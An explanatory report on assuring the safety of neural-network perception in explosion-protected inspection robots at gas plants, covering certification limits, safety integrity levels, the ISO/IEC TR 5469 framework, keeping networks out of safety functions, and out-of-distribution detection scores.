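# Safety assurance for learned perception in inspection robots at industrial and oil and gas sites

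## Inspection robots in hazardous plants and what they perceive

An inspection robot is a mobile machine that walks or drives a set route through an industrial plant, records the state of the equipment and sends the results to the site's operators and maintenance staff. Refineries, gas plants and offshore platforms are obvious places to use one, because routine inspection rounds there take workers past flammable and sometimes toxic gas. The robot records mostly pictures, heat images and sound, which software has to turn into statements such as "the gauge reads 6 bar" or "a person is ahead". That software is usually a neural network, a program that engineers train on examples instead of writing out its rules. Interpreting sensor data this way is called learned perception.

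Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long-established methods for doing this with a relief valve or an emergency stop, but no settled method for learned perception. Some would keep learned perception out of any function on which safety depends, some would check each input before the robot acts on it, and others would gather evidence about the network throughout its working life.

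### The robots now at work

On 27 October 2026, the Swiss company ANYbotics announced the first customer deliveries of ANYmal X, a four-legged robot for places where explosive gas may be present (Nakamura, 2026). According to Offshore Engineer, the customers include the Norwegian energy company Equinor and the ingredients maker DSM-Firmenich, and BP, Shell, Petronas and BASF are among the firms that had tried the robot since 2023. ANYbotics' *ANYmal X complete Five-Week Test Program at Equinor Lab* describes a trial inside the Kårstø gas plant in Norway, among pipes carrying hydrocarbons.

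ANYbotics planned its first deliveries for mid-2023, according to Wessling (2022), in *ANYbotics opens commercial orders for ANYmal quadruped*, but they came late, so the delivered product has been in service for only weeks. The company's publicity also gives a figure of 120,000 inspections a month, which MarineLink's *ANYbotics Delivers Explosion-Protected Inspection Robots for Offshore Energy* attributes to its existing robots in power, metals and materials plants.

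Taurob, an Austrian maker, has a longer record in oil and gas. ADNOC (2026), the Abu Dhabi state oil company, announced on 21 May 2026 that a Taurob inspector had begun autonomous rounds at its Taweelah Gas Compression Plant. The robot looks for gas leaks and hotspots with thermal cameras and lidar, which measures distance by laser. Its development goes back to the ARGOS challenge (Autonomous Robots for Gas and Oil Sites), which TotalEnergies and the French National Research Agency launched in 2014 and Taurob and its research partners won in 2017. Two later inspectors spent a year on a gas plant in Shetland and reached a "reliability level" of 97%. TotalEnergies does not define that figure, so it should not be read as the share of correct readings. In 2023 another pair started a six-month pilot on Pazflor, off Angola, with some 1,700 check points.

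A third machine, the ExR-2.5 from the Dutch firm ExRobotics, launched in North America on 23 June 2026. It photographs valves and gauges and monitors for the high-frequency sound of escaping gas, according to The Robot Report's *ExRobotics launches UL-certified inspection robot for hazardous environments* (2026).

### One round, from route to work order

The best public account of a single inspection round is in *Utilization of Robots for Autonomous Inspection in Offshore Unmanned Facilities* (2025), by Hara, Sakurai and Tanigawa of Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems. They ran EX ROVR, an explosion-proof robot from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, at a Yokogawa factory whose rooftop and outdoor stairs stood in for an offshore platform. The robot communicated with an on-site server over a private mobile network, since many platforms forbid outside connections.

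An operator first draws up the route and a scenario, which lists the points to visit and what to record at each. The management software starts the scenario, and the robot travels the route by itself while the operator follows its position on a 3D map. In the Yokogawa trial, the robot photographed a drain valve to show whether it was open, photographed dial gauges, measured gas near air conditioning units, and took sound and heat images of rotating machinery. An image analysis program then converted each gauge photograph into a numerical reading and attached it to the corresponding point on the map.

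A program can read a dial from four points in the image: the needle's pivot and tip, and the start and end of the scale. If the scale runs from 0 to 10 bar over 270 degrees, each 27 degrees represents 1 bar, so a program that places the needle tip 54 degrees too low on the scale reports 8 bar as 6.

Hara and colleagues tested the program on gauges in shade and at night, from up to 30 degrees to either side, and with dirt covering each of the four points in turn, then all four. They report accurate readings in every case but give no error figures or image count, so the result is encouraging but hard to use. Their test of the whole round was less demanding for the software, since the robot passed if it captured the specified data at every point on the round. Backlight and rain degraded the camera images during that test, but the conditions listed for the gauge test do not include rain.

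ANYbotics' software, Shift, files each finding under the equipment it concerns, tracks changes over time and passes findings to maintenance systems such as SAP, where they can become work orders. The Innovation Sandbox for AI's *Autonomous inspection robots*, a guide from the Canton of Zurich and the University of Zurich, describes a chemical plant where an ANYmal covers more than 120 visual, thermal and acoustic points per mission and reports deviations automatically. When a reading looks normal, staff have no reason to open the photograph it came from.

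### Moving, reading and handling

The Innovation Sandbox for AI lists three learned components in the ANYmal robot. The first produces the robot's gait and is trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward. The second finds routes and avoids obstacles. The third analyses inspection data and is trained by supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answer. For safety, it is more useful to sort perception by whether the robot then moves, reports a reading or handles equipment.

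Perception errors that affect the robot's movement cause harm immediately, because no person checks what the robot perceives before it moves. The robot may fail to detect a worker stepping out from behind a vessel, or misjudge the edge of a stair. Taurob (2025) lists its inspection robot at 85 kg and 0.45 metres per second. A collision at that speed carries less than 9 joules, about as much as a one-kilogram tool dropped from waist height, though this figure does not reflect the danger of being pinned against a railing. A fall on stairs is more dangerous. The same robot climbs stairs of up to 45 degrees, and if it fell three metres it would hit anyone below with about 2,500 joules.

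Reading errors cause harm indirectly, through what people then do or fail to do. If the software reports a high pressure as normal, no work order follows, and the next round may well repeat the mistake. According to the certification company Bureau Veritas, an ANYmal X can locate itself to within a centimetre, so a robot on a fixed schedule photographs the same dial from the same spot at the same hour, under the same glare. Repeated rounds therefore give less protection than their number suggests.

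Plants have other defences, such as fixed gas detectors and automatic shutdowns, and a leak that the robot misses will often trip one of these. But *ANYmal X*, ANYbotics' product page, advertises that the robot reaches equipment beyond the fixed sensors, where its reading may be the only one between visits by a person. False alarms matter too, because they send workers into the area that the robot was supposed to keep people out of. With 120,000 inspections a month, one wrong reading in a thousand would come to 120 a month.

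Handling is the job in which a perception error can most directly cause a process accident. If two identical handwheels are side by side and one has a faded tag, a robot that turns the wrong one may cut off cooling or open a line that a maintenance crew believes is shut. Taurob's operator robot, a product of the industrial project that grew out of the ARGOS challenge, has an arm that can open and close manual valves with up to about 150 newton-metres of torque. Taurob offers it with remote control or full autonomy. A person operating it remotely chooses the valve, though they see it only through the robot's cameras, while a fully autonomous robot would probably have to use learned perception to choose.

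ADNOC said in May 2026 that this robot would be operational by the end of the year, but as of early December there is no public report of it in regular service. TotalEnergies received one in early 2024 for trials at its test site in Lacq, in south-west France, but Taurob's own page still labelled it a "prototype" in August 2026. On 3 November, Khaleej Times' *Adnoc expands AI across energy operations, with 70 robotic use cases* (2026) still described it as a machine that ADNOC had been developing. Plants already face the risk of robots making errors in moving and reading, but the risk of a robot operating the wrong valve is, for now, one to plan for.

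### Hazardous zones and explosion protection

An explosion needs fuel, oxygen and an ignition source. In a gas plant, a leaking seal can bring fuel and oxygen together at any time, so much of the plant's design aims to exclude ignition sources. Engineers divide the plant into zones according to how often they expect an explosive atmosphere. In Zone 0, it is present continuously or for long periods, as in the space above the liquid in a tank. In Zone 1, according to PCN Europe, it is likely to occur occasionally in normal operation. In Zone 2, it should not occur in normal operation, and if it does, it lasts only a short time.

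Ordinary electronics are not allowed in these zones because a spark or a hot surface could ignite the gas. Equipment used there needs explosion protection certified under a scheme such as ATEX (European Union) or IECEx (international).

ANYmal X combines several kinds of explosion protection, according to Offshore Engineer. Sealed chambers filled with nitrogen hold the computer and the inspection equipment, keeping fuel and oxygen away from any spark inside. Sealing also makes the computer harder to cool, which limits the software it can run. The battery and the twelve leg actuators sit in flameproof casings. Gas may enter a casing and even ignite there, but the casing withstands the pressure and cools the escaping gases, so the flame does not spread to the air outside. Temperature monitors cut off components before they get too hot, and conductive feet drain away static charge.

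According to the ANYbotics page, Bureau Veritas has issued the company's robot an ATEX certificate for Zones 1 and 2, gas group IIB and temperature class T4. T4 means that no exposed surface may exceed 135 °C, and IIB excludes the most easily ignited gases, including hydrogen and acetylene. The robot may not enter Zone 0 or explosive dust, and it has to leave the hazardous area to recharge and to refill with nitrogen. Its IECEx certificate is pending an audit of the production line. EX ROVR's certificate covers hydrogen but allows hotter surfaces, so a refinery may allow EX ROVR in its hydrogen unit but not the ANYbotics robot.

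The safety certificates for ANYmal X and the ExR-2.5 do not cover perception. Bureau Veritas examined whether ANYmal X could ignite the gas around it. UL Solutions, the American firm that certified the ExR-2.5 under the UL 6260 standard, evaluated the risks of fire, explosion and electric shock, according to The Robot Report. A robot could keep either certificate even if it reported every gauge as normal regardless of the reading. When ANYbotics calls its robot "certified to operate safely in explosive atmospheres", "safely" refers only to ignition, though a reader may take it to cover the inspection as well.

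### Unfamiliar inputs and stated conditions

To train a gauge reader, engineers collect photographs of gauges with their correct values, called the training data, and adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs match those values. They then measure its accuracy on similar photographs that they held back. The measured accuracy applies to inputs like these photographs, but not to inputs that differ from the training data, which are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

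Conditions at a plant constantly change what an inspection robot's cameras record. Low sun causes glare on the glass of a dial, and steam from a vent drifts in front of it. A raindrop on the lens distorts the image of the needle. A maintenance crew repaints a gauge or replaces it with one whose scale starts at a different value. At night, a flare (the flame that burns off surplus gas) lights the scene orange, casts moving shadows and fills part of a thermal image with heat unrelated to the equipment. The network can only output a number, so it does so in all of these cases, and a wrong number can be indistinguishable from a correct one.

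Whether an input is OOD depends on the model as well as the scene. A night photograph is unfamiliar to a network trained only on daytime images, but not to one whose training data included night images. A network may still read an unfamiliar input correctly, such as a repainted gauge, or misread a clean, familiar gauge. An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those above a threshold, so that the robot can look again, stop or call a person. ANYmal already takes similar steps. According to the Innovation Sandbox for AI, it changes the camera angle when there is a reflection and takes additional recordings when a result is uncertain.

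The other way to deal with unfamiliar scenes is to state in advance where the system is meant to work. This statement, called the operational design domain (ODD), covers the site, light, weather and tasks. The published limits of ANYmal X would make a fair first draft: −10 to 50 °C, humidity of 5 to 95% without condensation, rain below 16 mm per hour, altitudes up to 2,000 metres, and navigation in complete darkness. But these limits are for the machine, and an ODD for the gauge reader would also need to cover steam, flares, dirty glass and types of gauge. For example, ANYmal X is rated to walk in moderate rain, but rain was one of the conditions that spoiled images in the Yokogawa trial, although that trial used another robot's camera.

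A scene can also satisfy every condition in the ODD and still be OOD, such as a newly repainted gauge on a mild, dry morning at an approved site. The ODD is a set of conditions written down beforehand, whereas whether an input is OOD depends on how it compares with the training data, so checking one does not replace checking the other.

### Safety functions and integrity levels

A safety function is one whose failure raises the risk of harm, so it must meet a reliability target. Examples are the emergency stop that cuts power to a robot's motors and the trip that shuts down a compressor when the pressure gets too high. Functional safety is the discipline of making such functions reliable enough. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, sorts reliability into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 covers rates from one dangerous failure in 100,000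 hours to one in a million hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter. SIL 2 therefore allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation.

The SIL 2 rating on Taurob's inspector robot applies only to its safety controller. For the operator robot, Taurob lists dial reading under third-party apps.

Whether learned perception counts as a safety function depends on how it is used. A network that detects people is a safety function if nothing else stops the robot, regardless of how the vendor describes it. If the network only slows the robot early and a separate certified sensor stops it, a failure of the network causes only minor discomfort. The same distinction applies to a gauge reader, which may supply data for a trend chart or replace a manual check that the plant relied on.

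The two uses require very different levels of reliability. A gauge reader that is right 99 times in 100 makes about one error in every round of 120 points. If the robot makes one round a day and only one error in a hundred is dangerous, there is still about one dangerous failure every 2,000 hours, which is about 500 times the maximum rate SIL 2 allows.

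## The case for keeping learned models out of safety functions

The network's error rate is about 500 times too high. Engineers can try to improve the network, or they can arrange the site so that nobody's safety depends on it. In the second approach, the network advises people and guides the robot on its round, while simple parts that engineers can verify separately prevent harm. The network's mistakes are then tolerable, as long as none of them can hurt anyone on its own.

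### What a trained network lacks

Engineers who build a safety function under IEC 61508 begin with a specification. For a pressure trip, it might read "close the inlet valve within two seconds when the pressure exceeds 9 bar". They trace that requirement to a particular transmitter, a few lines of logic and a valve, and list how each can fail. A tester can apply more than 9 bar to the transmitter and time the valve.

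Nobody can specify a gauge reader this way. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, is an international technical report on the problem. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report lists several difficulties in checking a trained model. The training data stands in for a specification, so there is no written requirement about glare to trace or test. If engineers add photographs of glare, the network may also change how it reads dirty dials, so they cannot test one remedy apart from the others. Conventional software tests follow the structure of the code, but a network's structure does not match the parts of the problem. Although the arithmetic is deterministic, people cannot in practice predict the output for a new photograph.

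According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the software part of IEC 61508 lists AI as not recommended at SIL 2 or above, partly because AI makes software harder to understand, predict and test. The table entry is a little narrower than this, since it concerns AI used for fault correction, and "not recommended" is weaker than a ban.

### Protection that works without the network

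The robot's first protection is an obstacle sensor of certified reliability, typically a laser scanner. It measures the distance to the nearest object and does not have to recognise the object. When the distance falls below a set limit, a safety controller stops the drive, whatever the navigation software has commanded. At 0.45 metres per second, the speed of Taurob's inspector, a robot takes a little over two seconds to reach an object a metre away. Workers can also stop the robot by hand with an emergency stop. The safety controller can also enforce a speed limit, which keeps the energy of a collision low, and an area limit, which keeps the robot out of places where even a slow collision would matter.

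Approved routes remove some hazards in advance. ANYbotics' *Autonomous inspection for oil & gas* says that the company validates each route against the actual site during commissioning and that stairs must have guardrails.

The plant's protection systems keep working even if the robot falls down those stairs. Fixed gas detectors raise alarms and can start a shutdown, pressure trips close valves, and relief valves open automatically. ANYbotics states that its robot's acoustic imaging and gas sensors "do not replace fixed safety systems, personal gas detectors or safety-rated alarms". Legal concerns give a vendor reason to claim less than this, even though claiming more could help sales, but an operator who uses the robot as a gas alarm still does so against the maker's advice. ANYbotics makes no similar statement there about gauge readings.

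People are the last layer. They review what the robot has found and decide what to do about it.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, describe such an arrangement for a related problem, refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, a group of small networks estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, and a second model forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators see the forecast with its margin of uncertainty and can act early. On a public dataset of releases in a test channel, the forecast concentrations were off by about 0.018 on average, while the sensors are precise to 0.01. A conventional controller shuts down the transfer when the gas reaches its lower flammability limit, whatever the forecast, so a forecast error cannot delay the shutdown. However, the forecast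 and the shutdown share sensors, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both.

The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and their partners also advise that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" (CISA and ASD's ACSC, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*). Their joint guidance, which NSA (2025) announced on 3 December 2025, covers AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical plant. It supports the case only indirectly, because a gauge reader is usually a much narrower model than a large language model. But the agencies' underlying concern, that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently, applies to gauge readers too.

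### The three uses of AI in TR 5469

ISO/IEC distinguish three uses of AI. It can be part of a safety function, as when a network that detects people is the only thing that stops the robot. It can control equipment that conventional safety functions keep safe, as when learned navigation steers a robot that a safety-rated scanner can stop. Engineers can also use it to design a safety function, such as by having it help write the stop logic.

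A robot built as described above falls under the second use, at least for movement. Gauge reading fits none of the three uses well, because the robot does not control the vessel whose pressure it reads. TR 5469 also has a finer scale of usage levels, which fits gauge reading better. The table gives a possible example from an inspection robot for each level.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
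|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automated decisions in a safety system | A network alone decides when to stop for a person |
| A2 | Works in a safety system but makes no such decisions | A network checks the obstacle scanner for faults |
| B1, B2 | Helps only during development of a safety system | A tool helps engineers write the stop logic |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A gauge reader's misses leave more work for the pressure trip |
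| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A network sorts old photographs for the archive |

A second scale sorts the technology by how well engineers can check it. They can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text.

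At level D, engineers may use any class of AI and apply ordinary risk reduction around it. At level C, Class II AI must meet extra requirements, and Class III AI has no accepted route. The case for separation depends heavily on showing that a robot's perception is at level D, which is harder than it looks. ISO/IEC's example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Flehmig and colleagues place their hydrogen forecaster at level D, but its purpose is to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns, which sounds more like level C. A gauge reader is hard to classify for the same reason.

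TR 5469 is guidance, and Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024* points out that nobody can certify a product to it. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation.

### A misread gauge

For example, a vessel built for 10 bar might normally run at 6. About once a year, a control valve sticks and the pressure rises over several days. A dial shows the rise. A pressure trip with its own transmitter closes the inlet at 9 bar, and a spring-loaded relief valve opens at 9.5 bar.

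This time the pressure has reached 8 bar when the robot comes past. Glare on the glass makes the software report 6 bar, and nobody raises a work order. The next day the pressure passes 9 bar and the trip closes the inlet. If the trip had failed, the relief valve would have opened at 9.5 bar and sent the gas to the flare. The company loses some production, but the vessel holds because neither device uses the robot's reading.

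The misreading still reduces safety. Suppose that a worker on the round would catch nine in ten of these faults before the pressure reached 9 bar, and that the trip and the relief valve each fail once in 100 demands. With the worker, the pressure gets past both devices 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. If the robot replaces the worker and misreads the dial every time, the pressure gets past both once in 10,000 years. These figures are invented and assume that the layers fail independently, which would not be true if one blocked pipe fed both the transmitter and the relief valve.

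Defenders of separation would therefore require the trip and the relief valve to meet the plant's target on their own. If once in 10,000 years is good enough, the gauge reader can only improve on it. But if the target is once in 100,000 years and the engineers counted on the worker's round to reach it, the safety case now depends partly on the robot.

### When staff stop walking the round

Workers on a round also notice things that nobody asked them to record, such as a smell of gas, a new vibration or a puddle under a flange. When a robot does the round instead, the site loses these observations and has to rely on its fixed systems, which have a poor record.

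Hilditch and McNay, in *Addressing the Problem of Poor Gas Leak Detection Rates*, examined 2,619 gas releases that operators on the UK continental shelf reported between 1992 and 2015. Fixed detectors apparently missed 48.5% of them, including 55 of the 152 major ones. Someone or something else must have noticed the missed releases, since they are on record. Leaving out the minor leaks raised the detection rate only from 51.5% to 55.5%, although a common explanation in the industry is that small leaks, which the detectors are not meant to catch, lower the rate. Hilditch and McNay also found no support for the idea that people usually raise the alarm before the gas reaches a detector, though their check was preliminary.

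Detectors spaced about 5 metres apart caught 97% of simulated releases. Hilditch and McNay looked at 27 real layouts and found this arrangement in 12, of which only five covered at least 80% of the area. *Acoustic leak detection*, a page from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, warns that fixed detectors may miss plumes in well-ventilated areas and puts their detection efficiency at 65%. Another HSE page gives about 60%. The two figures probably draw on overlapping release reports, so neither independently confirms the other. Detection may be better in an enclosed onshore compressor hall.

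The robot may also inspect the site's protective equipment. ANYbotics lists valve positions and alarm lights among the things its robot inspects. Many relief valves have an isolating valve beneath them, which must stay open. If a crew leaves the isolating valve closed after maintenance and the robot's software reports it as open, the relief valve can't protect the vessel, and nothing else will reveal this until the pressure rises.

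Defenders reply that poor gas detection is a reason to install better detectors, and that relying on a neural network instead would only hide the problem. Sites can also keep some manual rounds, perhaps weekly instead of daily. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely on AI lose the skills to work without it, so these rounds would also keep them in practice. For the isolating valve, a lock and a signed check after maintenance are better than any camera. These arguments are sound for hazards that have their own trip or lock, but less convincing for open-air leaks, where even a good grid of fixed detectors may miss the gas and the robot's round may be the only frequent check left.

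### Reviewing findings across a fleet

ANYbotics' software analyses 120,000 inspections every month. If people reviewed them at 30 seconds each, the work would take 1,000 hours a month, which is a full-time job for six or seven people. The cost would be affordable if it were spread over all of the company's customers.

Attention is the tighter limit on human review. If one reading in a thousand is wrong, a reviewer will find one error in about eight hours of checking, and few people stay alert that long. In practice, staff mainly check the deviations that the software reports, so they catch false alarms but miss unreported deviations, such as a pressure of 8 bar that the software read as 6. False alarms also distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, according to the agencies' guidance.

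A better scheme relies on the tendency of a robot's errors to repeat. In an hour, a person can check one photograph from each point on a 120-point route against the value the software reported. A monthly check will find most of the dials that the software always misreads, but it will miss errors that come and go with the weather. It may also miss an error that appears only when the needle is high, because photographs of a dial that has stood at 6 bar all month don't show how the software would read 8 bar. Engineers can partly fill that gap at commissioning by testing the software on photographs of the same type of gauge at other settings. Where a vessel has a pressure transmitter, a few lines of ordinary code can compare the transmitter's output with every dial reading. Engineers could also use an OOD detector to select which photographs people check.

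### When the robot turns valves

The obstacle sensor, speed limit and approved route make a robot's movement safe, but they would not stop it from turning the wrong handwheel once it reaches the right place. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The plant's trips would limit the harm from some mistakes. For example, a high-temperature trip may shut down the unit if the robot closes a cooling water valve. But closing the isolating valve under a relief valve removes a layer of protection and may not set off an alarm.

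Defenders answer that the robot should not choose the valve. TR 5469 describes a "safety cage", in which a conventional function restricts a learned component to a set of safe actions. An operator could authorise one valve for one job, and the robot could confirm it from a coded tag before the controller releases the arm. If the tag uses an error-checking code, dirt should make it unreadable rather than cause a misreading. Mechanical locks, the best part of the scheme because they need no software, can hold the valves that must never move during operation.

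ISO and IEC warn that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it is no longer useful. Some loss of usefulness seems tolerable here, because a robot that only works out how to grip a handwheel chosen by a person still saves someone a walk into the hazardous zone. But full autonomy, which Taurob offers as an option on its operator robot, would be hard to reconcile with this view if it meant that a network chose the valve.

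### Hazards that a simple sensor cannot recognise

A distance sensor works well when the hazard is a solid, opaque object in its path, but not every hazard in a plant is like that. A laser beam can pass through a clear plastic barrier. The robot must treat open grating as floor, even though it is full of holes, but not the gap left by a missing panel. Telling grating from a gap is a recognition task, which is what learned perception is for. Flehmig and colleagues concede that a conventional controller may not be able to handle images reliably.

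Boston Dynamics' instructions for its four-legged robot, Spot, illustrate these limits. *How Spot Avoids Obstacles* warns that the robot may hit people or objects even with obstacle detection switched on, and that it may miss moving obstacles. The older *Spot User Guide* says that transparent, mirrored or very bright obstacles can confuse the system, and that the robot may not avoid low objects such as human feet. A copy of that guide, the *SPOT User manual*, adds that Spot cannot detect cliff edges and may walk off them. Spot's depth cameras are not a certified safety scanner, but most sensors that depend on reflected light have difficulty with glass and missing floor.

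Defenders of this position again propose physical measures. Boston Dynamics tells users to block edges with guardrails or netting, and a site can put opaque strips on clear barriers at the height of the scanner. A crew that lifts a floor panel already has to fence off the hole to protect people, and the same work permit can suspend the robot's route. A learned detector may also help, provided that it can stop the robot but never override a stop. If the detector fails, the robot is no worse off than without it, as long as the fences are in place. A site that relies on the detector to catch missing panels has made it a safety function.

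A robot on wheels or tracks can usually cut its power and stand still, but a legged robot needs its motors to stay upright. Spot sits down three seconds after it loses its connection to the controller and switches off its motors five seconds later. On stairs, it may slide or fall as it sits. ANYmal walks using a learned controller, so a controlled sit-down may also depend on a neural network unless the maker provides a separate routine.

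ISO has acknowledged that the existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not address machines that balance actively. Its planned standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is still a committee draft, and according to the German standards body DIN it does not cover explosive atmospheres. For now, anyone who wants to keep learned models out of safety functions can keep people off the stairs while the robot is on them, or choose a robot with tracks.

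## The case for checking each input before the robot acts

Guardrails, tracks and certified scanners can make a robot's movements safe, but they don't stop the software from misreading a dial or wrongly reporting an isolating valve as open. The second view is that the robot should test each input before anyone relies on the result. If a photograph resembles those engineers used to measure the network's accuracy, the robot reports the reading. Otherwise, it withholds the reading and takes a fallback action, such as looking again or calling a person.

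### Why a good test result is not enough

Engineers cannot apply a gauge-reading network's measured accuracy to a photograph taken through steam, and they cannot rely on the network's own confidence instead. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it random noise. On average, the network assigned a probability of 91% to the digit it predicted.

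Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this flaw is built into a very common type of network. A ReLU network is made of units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a linear formula in each. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters one region and stays there. In that region, the top class's lead over the others grows in proportion to the multiplier, so the network's confidence approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues concede that the theorem does not apply directly to camera images, because pixels have a maximum brightness, but the noise experiment suggests that images can cause the same overconfidence.

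Engineers should collect more photographs, but no collection will cover a plant for years. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) list reasons why inputs drift from the training data: a camera mount wears and starts to vibrate, fog is thicker than the designers expected, or an operator moves the system to a new place. Some cases are also too rare, expensive or dangerous to record, and in a gas plant these are often the cases that matter most. A site may have thousands of photographs of a vessel at its normal 6 bar and none at 9 bar, because its staff work hard to keep the pressure from getting that high. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) conclude that engineers cannot maintain assurance through such changes unless they monitor the model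 in operation.

Checking inputs could also reduce human review. If a detector flagged 1% of ANYbotics' 120,000 monthly inspections, people would review 1,200 photographs, which would take ten hours instead of the 1,000 hours needed to review them all. The saving is only worthwhile if those 1,200 include most of the wrong readings.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

Hodge and colleagues describe the problem as a set of nested regions. The largest contains everything the system could ever encounter. The ODD lies within it, and the model covers only part of the ODD. Even that part has gaps where training did not work well. An input can therefore be unfamiliar because it falls outside the ODD, in a part of the ODD that the model does not cover, or in one of the gaps.

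A robot may encounter conditions outside its ODD. For example, a gauge reader's ODD might allow rain up to 16 mm per hour, and a cloudburst could exceed that limit. The operator might also lend the robot to a plant with digital displays, which its ODD doesn't cover. A rain sensor or a list of approved sites is often enough to catch these cases without a learned detector.

An input can meet every condition in the operational design domain (ODD) even though the training data has no examples like it. For instance, the ODD might allow any daylight, while the engineers took all their training photographs between May and August. In January, the sun is low enough to shine between two columns and cast a bright line that looks like a second needle on a dial. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are mainly meant for cases like this.

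**Some inputs are represented in the training data but poorly learned.** Suppose only 40 of 5,000 training photographs show the needle in the top fifth of the scale, and the network fits the other 4,960 well but gives readings that are too low for those 40. A new photograph of a dial at 8 bar resembles the 40, so it may well pass a familiarity check even though the network outputs 6 bar. Hodge and colleagues count this region as out-of-distribution (OOD) with respect to the model, but a detector that only compares inputs with the training data is unlikely to find it. Engineers would do better to measure accuracy separately for each part of the scale.

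Input checks cannot catch every kind of error. Hodge and colleagues describe a "concept shift", in which the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes. If engineers lower a vessel's permitted pressure from 10 bar to 7, a photograph of the needle at 8 bar looks the same as before, but "normal" is now the wrong label. Somebody has to update the software when the limit changes.

Hodge and colleagues also warn against assuming that unfamiliar inputs are unsafe. A detector that flags every repainted pipe wastes time without making the site safer.

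### Scores from the network's output

In every formula below, a higher score means a less familiar input. The simplest OOD detectors reuse numbers that the network has already computed. Take a network that classifies a valve as open or closed. Just before its final step, it gives each class a number called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits f₁ to fₙ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(fₙ)]

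Hendrycks and Gimpel use the largest of these probabilities as the measure of familiarity, which gives the OOD score

s(x) = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

Relying on this score assumes that the network is less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that this is usually true, even though the network's probabilities are far too high. The score misses any input on which the network is confidently wrong.

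Softmax also discards useful information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose that a familiar photograph produces logits of 9 for open and 2 for closed, and an unfamiliar one produces 5 and −2. The difference is 7 both times, so both photographs get a probability of 99.9% for open. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, propose a score that keeps the overall level of the logits, called the energy:

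E(x) = −ln[exp(f₁) + … + exp(fₙ)]

The familiar photograph now scores −9.0 and the unfamiliar one −5.0, so the unfamiliar one stands out. Liu and colleagues show the same effect with real images. A network trained on animals and vehicles was 100% confident about a familiar picture and 99% confident about a picture of a house number. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 for the familiar picture and −7.11 for the house number.

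Energy works if familiar inputs produce large logits, which training tends to bring about. It misses an unfamiliar object that strongly resembles a known class. On many valves, a lever lying across the pipe means closed. If a crew installs a type that works the other way round, an open valve will produce a large logit for closed and a low energy, as a familiar input would. Hein and colleagues' argument applies to energy too, because logits can grow without limit on inputs far from the training data. They conclude that no method that uses only the classifier's output can identify such inputs. Energy also can't be applied directly to a gauge reader that outputs a single number, because it has no logits. Engineers would have to redesign it to choose among, say, 100 positions on the scale.

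### Distances between features

Before it computes logits, a network summarises the image as a long list of numbers, called features. A typical list has about a thousand entries. Similar images should have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new image lies from the training images. The Mahalanobis distance does this with averages:

s(x) = minⱼ (φ(x) − μⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μⱼ)

Here φ(x) is the feature list of the new image, μⱼ is the average list for training images of class j, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ measures each departure from the average against the normal spread. If the features are uncorrelated, a departure of 1 in a feature with a standard deviation of 2 adds 0.25 to the score, while the same departure in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 100.

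The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that several strong image models violate both assumptions. In these models, the overall size of the numbers in the feature list varies far more than it should, and images with small numbers score as familiar even when they are not. Black or single-colour images often pass for this reason. In a plant, steam that fills the whole frame or a glove left over the lens could have the same effect. Müller and Hein scaled every feature list to length 1 before measuring, which improved detection consistently across 44 models.

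Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, do without the Gaussian assumption. They store the scaled feature list z of every training image and measure the distance from the new image to its k-th nearest neighbour:

s(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

For one set of 50,000 training images, the method used k = 50. When k is above 1, a single odd photograph in the training set cannot by itself make images that resemble it seem familiar. The method still assumes that unfamiliar images lie far away in feature space. Whether they do depends on how the network learned its features.

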